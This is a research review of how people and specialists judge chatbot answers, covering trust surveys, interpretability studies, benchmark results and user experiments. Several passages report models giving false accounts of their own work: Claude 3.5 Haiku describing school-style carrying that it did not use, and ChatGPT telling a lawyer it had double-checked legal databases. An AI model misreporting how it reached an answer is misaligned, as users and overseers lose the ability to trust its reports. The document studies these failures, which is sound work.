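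Researchers have looked for the illusion in people's understanding of AI. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied people without technical training who read explanations of an AI system's individual predictions and had to work out how the system behaved overall. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, these users felt they understood the system but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. This failure matters more for judging answers than an inability to describe the mechanism, because people who can't predict what a system will do can't predict its mistakes. However, the system was not a chatbot. In another experiment, students rated their understanding of ChatGPT lower after trying to explain how it works, but they found it no less acceptable to use its text in assignments.

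### Beliefs that chatbots have minds

Some surveys seem to show that most people think chatbots are conscious. *Is AI conscious?* (2024), a University of Waterloo press release about research by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, reported that two-thirds of respondents saw some degree of consciousness in tools like ChatGPT.

That figure depends on counting even slight doubt as a yes. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 American adults rate ChatGPT from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious experiences". Although 57% chose a number above 1, the median was only 6. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), reports a May 2024 survey that asked for probabilities instead. The median American adult gave a 5% chance that some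 AI system already had subjective experience, and the median AI researcher gave 1%. For 2100, the medians were 60% for the public and 70% for the researchers, so the public's estimates were not consistently higher.

It is unclear whether the public is becoming more willing to see chatbots as conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a growing readiness to see current AI as conscious, though still far less than for living things. But in Colombatto and colleagues' 2024 sample, 43% flatly denied that ChatGPT was conscious, compared with 33% in the sample from 13 months earlier. Beliefs also differ by product. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika, a companion app, rated their chatbot's sentience at 5.43 on average, while ChatGPT users rated theirs at 2.14. Replika's design may encourage belief in its sentience, or people already inclined to believe in it may choose Replika.

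*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people can call a chatbot conscious without believing it, and that they often imply consciousness indirectly, for example by saying that it "cares".

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see ChatGPT as more conscious are more likely to follow its advice. The test used 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants answered, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then switch. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers. The analysis gave strong evidence that participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to switch, although they did report trusting it more in general. Participants who rated it as more intelligent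 switched more often, as did those who reported more trust across the whole sample.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how well these people could tell good advice from bad. When the advice contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time, but their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. These averages imply that they adopted about 60% of the right advice that contradicted them and 57% of the wrong advice. The ratio is about 1.05, where 1 means they could not tell the two apart. They saw only the name of a country, with no reasoning or source, so they could judge the advice only by what they knew about populations.

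### Use, trust and explanations of errors

By February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Of those users, 86% searched for information with them and 42% asked for medical advice. Some 37% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, which is not the same as confidence in spotting errors. Among non-users, 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them, while 60% said they were not interested.

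How much people say they trust AI depends on the question. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all. In another YouGov poll, which ended on 2 April, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45% trusted it not much or not at all. People also use AI despite distrusting it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from June and July, found that 49% of the heaviest users expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online.

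Whether "a fair amount" or "not much" trust is a mistake depends on the model and the question, so asking people how they respond to errors is more informative. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) did this for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, using a mostly open-ended online survey of 192 German-speaking people. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% had noticed some. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%.

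Some respondents who lost trust first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given, a doubt that applies to correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Others, about 11%, said they adjust their trust to the stakes. One participant trusted an answer completely if a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. The stakes don't change how likely the answer is to be right, so this makes no sense taken literally. But the participant may have meant that they want more certainty before acting when the stakes are higher, which is reasonable.

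Ryser and colleagues conclude that users calibrate their trust to the context. Their participants describe being more careful when more is at stake, but establishing that their trust was calibrated would require comparing it with how often the answers were right. Of those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. The invented titles for Kalai's dissertation had no such flaw. People can report only the errors they have caught, so someone who had believed many convincing falsehoods could honestly report none. One participant wrote that they had not noticed any hallucinations but could not rule out having been affected.

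## What specialists believe and how well they predict

People who build or study language models know far more about how the models work than the public does. Yet they disagree on basic questions about what the mechanism implies, and the abilities of new models have often surprised them. This suggests that knowing the mechanism is not enough to judge a model. Specialists repeatedly argue over three claims: that a language model only predicts the next word, that it cannot reason, and that it understands as people do.

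### "It only predicts the next word"

Pre-training consists of predicting the next token, and a finished chatbot still produces its answer one token at a time. Saying that a model "only" predicts the next token adds the claim that, internally, the network picks each word without preparing for later ones.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024 developed by their employer, Anthropic. Single neurons usually serve several purposes, so the team built a substitute network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a place or a rhyme. They traced which features influenced which others as the substitute produced an answer. Because the substitute copies the original imperfectly, they then strengthened or suppressed the same features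 in the real model and checked whether its output changed as expected.

In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the middle of the line to lead up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

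Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise the rest, or the method may have missed the plan. They also report that their tools gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes. They show that one model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance. This is compatible with next-token prediction, because a network that has already chosen "rabbit" can better predict the words that lead to it. Chess players also plan ahead, though they make one move at a time.

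Specialists with every reason to know the mechanism therefore guessed wrong about what it would do with a nursery-level rhyme.

### "It cannot reason"

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests begun by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes a careful version of this claim in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that base models can only recall and blend patterns from their training text, so they fail at unfamiliar tasks, even elementary ones. It says reasoning models "excel at reasoning", but only in fields that the base model already knows well and where software can check the answers. The foundation contrasts them with people, whose ability to reason it considers independent of what they know about a field. That contrast seems too sharp, because doctors and chess players also reason much better inside their own fields than outside them.

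Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and features representing Texas became active inside the model. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore helped to cause the answer, although the model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This result complicates the foundation's view of base models but doesn't refute it, because joining two familiar facts is still much easier than working out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

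Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra builds something like them. It solved the foundation's newest puzzles partly by writing notes about objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He thinks the main open question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

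The leading models of late 2026 can reason, if reasoning means working out unfamiliar rules and using them to reach a goal. How far this ability extends is an open empirical question. Whether to use the same word for it as for human reasoning is a matter of interpretation, and the answer would not help a user tell whether a particular chain of steps contains a mistake.

### "It understands as we do"

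Few specialists defend this claim in full, and researchers have been divided over a much weaker one. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and analysed answers from 327 people who had each recently published at least two papers in the field. Fifty-one percent agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Sixty-seven percent agreed that a model could do so if it also learned from images or other data.

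Agreement with the text-only statement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Researchers in both places know how training works, so something else must explain a gap that large. Part of it may come from the word "understand", which Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined. They asked people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. The sample was also only about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and it leaned towards Americans and Twitter users.

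In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 1% chance that any AI system already had subjective experience. Someone who gave that answer could still agree with the 51% about understanding, because understanding a sentence may not require feeling anything.

Studies of network internals provide evidence for both sides. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much of the computation was shared. Of 27 features in the parts that looked independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts. The team then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, but only after the team raised the inserted features to six times their normal strength. This looks like a concept that does not depend on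 particular words. But the team also found that the same model adds two numbers using a method that few people would recognize.

### Why a model's account of itself is poor evidence

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36 + 59. Inside the network, one group of features estimated the result at around 92, and another used the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the computation again for this longer conversation and found the same estimate and the same memorized last digit.

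This is probably because the model learned to explain addition and to add in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where most explanations describe carrying. Its ability to add came from adjustments to its weights that reduced its errors, and nothing in training made the resulting method match the explanation. When asked for an explanation, the network generates more text without reliable access to the computation behind its first answer.

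The explanation can still be useful as an argument. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add, so a reader can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95. But the explanation does not accurately describe what the model did. This inaccuracy matters most when the description is the reason to believe the answer, as when ChatGPT told a lawyer that it had double-checked legal databases.

The addition feature was also, unexpectedly, active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had represented roughly when the journal began, and it added the volume number to reach 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. A reader who sees a correct date in a reference might assume that the model remembered it, and the model's own explanation could not establish whether it did.

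The intermediate steps that reasoning models display do not appear to solve this problem. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which 80 people read such steps and tried to identify which ones depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Even when a substantial majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Neither background nor experience predicted who did better. The sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage for specialists, but a large one should have shown up.

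Models' statements about AI in general have a similar weakness. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that many models, when asked about the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, typically answered about 10%, with little variation, although people disagree widely. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. The paper concludes that the figure is plausibly an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. Three chatbots that each answer "about 10%" are therefore like followers of Goldman's guru, whose agreement adds little evidence because they rely on the same source. More expensive models gave higher figures, and the paper leaves open whether newer systems have begun to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities. But price is only a rough guide to ability,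 and a pattern across models doesn't show how any one of them arrived at its figure.

Some specialists have an advantage here because they can intervene in the network, as Lindsey's team did. The advantage is narrow because even Anthropic cannot explain most of what its own models do, and outsiders usually can't examine the inside of a commercial model. Marcus was disappointed that scientists knew so little about how GPT-6 Astra works, and said this left him less confident about what it could and couldn't do. When he reads a chatbot's explanation of itself, he has much the same evidence as any other user.

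### How well researchers knew their own field

Michael and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict what percentage of the others would agree with each statement. On average, respondents predicted that 49% would agree that language models could understand language, close to the actual 51%. But they expected 47% to agree that bigger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing, and only 17% did. This was the largest prediction error in the survey, and it suggests that researchers thought the view was much more common than it was because the minority who held it were vocal.

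People who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The 5% who were completely confident were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. That 5% is about 16 people, too few to show that confidence made predictions worse, though some studies of users who know more about AI also find overconfidence.

Specialists who misjudge their colleagues may still judge models well, but few of the survey's predictions about models can be scored yet. Half of the respondents thought that solving some important language problems would require explicit structures drawn from linguistics. The systems that followed were mostly larger networks with more training, which counts against that view. But developers also added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, which partly supports those who doubted that scaling alone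 would be enough. Thirty percent expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half within ten years, a forecast that runs until 2032.

Scores on Chollet's original test rose from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o over four years. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and by the end of 2024 Chollet had concluded that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

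### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be hard for the models that had beaten its earlier tests. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve 100% of the games. This means that, for each game, at least two out of ten members of the public finished every level on their first attempt, so an individual might well fail some games.

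Finishing is not enough for a high score. For each completed level,

level score = (actions a good human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²,

with a limit slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. The testers stop a run at about five times the typical human number, so a model that finished everything at the slowest permitted pace would still score about 4%. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% and the worst of the four listed scored 0.10%. They had left most levels unfinished.

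ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's running list of scores, records what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

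The highest scores come from an easier set-up than the one used in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry only its visible notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 needed similar help to reach 100%. The fairest comparison is therefore between less than 1% in March and 62.7% in September, which is still a very large increase.

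Chollet expected rapid progress, but not this rapid. In February he wrote that the test would last "about one year", according to a Hacker News discussion involving intenex. He also warned that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted it. After the September results, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and he brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He was wrong about the speed by a factor of two, which is a smaller error than most people would have made after seeing scores below 1%.

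The foundation's staff also wrongly predicted that even a model able to solve the games would need many more actions than a person. With OpenAI's software, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly binary, because once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

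The lower part of the table may matter more to a user than the record. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% four days before Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. The same outline describes both models, and nobody could have derived either score from it, so a specialist who wanted to know which one could handle an unfamiliar game would have had to test them.

Tests can rank the same models differently. Pixel Magazine notes that Epoch AI, a research group, combined more than 50 tests and put GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead of every other model. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it the same overall score as its predecessor and placed Claude Fable 5.1 above it. Published figures can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. Users who rely on test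 results therefore have to check the set-up and the date as well as the model's version.

### Forecasters who shortened their timelines

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies' own staff. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. It regularly publishes revisions to its forecasts, so readers can see how these specialists' views change.

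In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. They had improved their model and evidence, and felt "somewhat more confident".

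Less than three months later, they brought their forecasts forward sharply. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

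Nobody knows yet whether the new forecast is better than the old one. The revision shows that a team with detailed knowledge, a mathematical model and a habit of checking itself became more confident shortly before encountering evidence it had not foreseen. The revision also relies heavily on a single rough estimate about one company.

Kokotajlo's own record includes a notable success, a story-like forecast he wrote in 2021 of the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, and among many forecasters some will do well by luck. Still, the forecast is some evidence that specialists can foresee developments in AI. Predicting next year's models is much harder than judging an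 answer that is already on the screen, so poor forecasts don't show that specialists are bad at judging answers.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

METR's randomized study of software developers comes closer to everyday use. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers therefore knew the subject, the code and, in broad terms, the tools.

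| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 24% less |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less |
| What METR measured | 19% more |

The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even if it was only 2%, the developers were wrong about the direction, and they hardly changed their minds after doing the work.

METR tested how well developers judge their own productivity and did not ask them to sort right answers from wrong ones. A developer could have spotted every bad suggestion and still lost time reading, correcting and discarding them, while someone who accepted bad code could have finished faster. The study suggests that expertise in the work doesn't guarantee an accurate sense of whether a tool is helping.

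METR (2025) warns that readers might take the result to mean that AI tools were generally useless, although METR's other research showed them completing tasks that take people an hour or two. A participant describes another limit of the result in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He kept some important or daunting tasks out of the study because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

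A second study, which began in August 2025, had this problem on a larger scale. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes the true gain was probably larger than its figures, but considers the data very weak evidence of how large.

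Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a proven productivity boost. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on context. The old finding that AI slowed experienced developers down therefore can't be applied to current tools. METR could not reliably measure the gap between perceived and measured speed the second time, so that gap may have closed too.

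People's estimates have meanwhile become much larger. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. For March 2025, during the first trial, respondents estimated that their work with AI was 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without it. The trial gives a reason to doubt such figures, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because the survey asked different people a different question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind, although their work may instead have benefited less.

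## Experiments on how ordinary users judge answers

Ordinary users have to decide whether to believe the answers they get. Researchers study this by recruiting people online, showing them answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and recording which ones they believe. Participants usually do only a little better than chance. But the researchers often made the task hard on purpose, so a low score doesn't mean that people are fooled as often in everyday use.

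### How much people can tell from the answer alone

Steyvers and colleagues asked 122 American adults to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions, with the model's answer and the explanation it gave by default. Two groups saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. A third group saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time, PaLM 2 50%, and the small GPT-4o 63%.

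The participants' AUC was 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 0.60 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC for the models' hidden probabilities was at least 0.75, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

Calibration varied more between question types. On the multiple-choice questions, people were far too trusting. Their expected calibration error was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models' own probabilities. On the trivia questions, the error was 0.17, close to the model's 0.14. The trivia group had nearly the right level of trust overall but was no better than the multiple-choice group at picking out wrong answers.

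The multiple-choice groups also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. In 82% of cases, including those from a follow-up experiment, people chose the same option as the model. Their answers were slightly less accurate than the model's, at 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5 and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2. When people chose a different option, the model had been right only 39% of the time, so they had found some of its weaker answers. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time.

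People who thought they knew a topic well were slightly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it than people who didn't (AUC 0.600 versus 0.579), but the difference could be due to chance. Participants rated their own knowledge, so actual expertise might still help.

The choice of questions probably lowered the scores. Steyvers and colleagues sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, so the sample included many low-confidence answers. On the full set of 5,000 trivia questions, the same model was right 85% of the time, and its probabilities had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 on the sample. People might also find it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones in a more typical mix.

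### Longer, surer and chattier answers

In the follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the explanations they showed to 179 other people. For each answer, the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and added a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

Participants trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures that ability and is 0.5 at chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of quality. Length, like an expert's vocabulary, is a better sign of knowledge in a person than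 in a language model.

Stated confidence strongly affected whether people believed an answer. They believed "sure" most, then "somewhat sure", then "not sure". The researchers had produced all three versions of every answer, so the wording was unrelated to the model's internal probabilities. They then selected the cases where the two matched, with "not sure" attached to a low probability and "sure" to a high one. In those cases, the participants' AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o.

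These figures make the results look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high probability that gave the best results on the same data. The average for GPT-3.5 across all the boundaries they tried was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for default explanations.

People can therefore use a good cue even if they don't know where it comes from. Following the advice to ignore how confident a chatbot sounds would waste information if a developer linked confidence to accuracy. The matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because people who learn that option A is doubtful still don't know whether B, C or D is right.

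A friendly manner can also make false answers more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news release, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it a question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some answers were more conversational than others, and people found those more credible.

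The assistant gave everyone false information, so the experiment measured trust but could not measure how well people could tell true answers from false ones. A conversational style may make people more willing to believe true answers too.

### Explanations and displayed reasoning

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how the material that chatbots usually include with an answer affects people's judgement. In the study, 308 American adults answered yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a made-up AI system. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

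The main experiment used questions that fewer than half of the 50 people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight questions, and Theta answered four of them incorrectly. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves. Researchers later reused this task to test a video about how language models work.

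| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

With no other information, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the questions were chosen from those that most people get wrong, so the false answer often seemed more plausible. It doesn't mean that chatbots' errors are generally more convincing than their correct answers.

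Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Replies with an explanation but no links were rated almost the same on average whether the answer was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51).

Explanations may be more useful when a reader can follow the steps. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but would struggle to solve the problems. The model was DeepSeek R1, which shows its full chain of thought. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

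Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw the chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two acceptance rates, where 1 means no discrimination.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio |
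|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% in the chain-of-thought group and 40.9% in the two-sided group. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

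The paper attributes the poor result without explanations to the participants' limited knowledge, but the researchers recruited all five groups in the same way. Participants shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, so these arguments may well be the best option. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance. The results show at most that explanations seemed to help people recognize right answers and had no clear effect on how often they accepted wrong ones.

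Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the chain of thought helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they did not. However, their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8%) than when they did not (66.7%). People are thus much more likely to accept an answer when they feel they have followed the reasoning, but in this experiment that feeling was a poor guide to whether they should accept it.

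Among participants who saw no explanation, those who thought they knew the solution before seeing the AI's answer judged 80.0% of answers correctly, compared with about 47% for those who were less sure or had no idea. The groups were small, but this difference is much larger than any difference between types of explanation.

### Links, contradictions and the problem of noticing

Links were the only addition in Kim's experiment that helped people judge both right and wrong answers. Compared with an answer alone, links raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten.

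Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer only 37.0% of the time, although the pages were real and relevant and seemed mostly accurate. People who didn't open a link were right 24.2% of the time. Because people chose whether to click, part of this difference may come from the kind of person who does.

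Adding links to a bare wrong answer also raised participants' confidence in their own final answer, from 4.92 to 5.43 on the seven-point scale. A link about thyme likewise wrongly reassured the student who thought it came from the National Health Service.

In an earlier, smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use the real ChatGPT, which could search the web. Across 48 tasks, its first answer was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the person ended up agreeing with it. The researchers then suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, and had people repeat the tasks. Only three of 47 answers changed. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and some people said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. Of the 11 cases where someone got the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, seven involved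 checking sources.

A contradiction in a reply can also reveal that its answer is wrong. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation put the country's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction, but they still did so 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when there was no contradiction.

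This comparison is rough because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT to argue for the wrong answer. A model that defends a false claim while reproducing true figures may contradict itself more often than one that makes an unprompted mistake, so ordinary errors could be harder to spot.

People generally act on the errors they notice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a model's text and later asked people what they had noticed. Participants who reported noticing the planted error agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing and 90% for those who only suspected that something was wrong.

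Vague suspicion was therefore nearly useless. This is evidence against general warnings that chatbots make mistakes, which may produce only vague suspicion, and in favour of anything that directs people to the specific error. People noticed the specific problem in 50% of the faulty replies, or in 40% when the model had asked clarifying questions first, a difference that could be due to chance.

Liao and Sundar's health experiment fits this pattern. According to McVerry, some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply, which some were required to press and others could choose to press. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among those who pressed the button, and nearly half did when it was optional. Pressing a button takes much less work than reading three web pages, which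 may be why so many more people checked. The assistant gave everyone false information, so it is unknown whether the button would also have increased trust in true information.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required people to give an answer, but in real life they can also decide that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes that decision. Across five experiments, 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also get an answer from a chatbot based on Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions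 wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with stored answers to rule out technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

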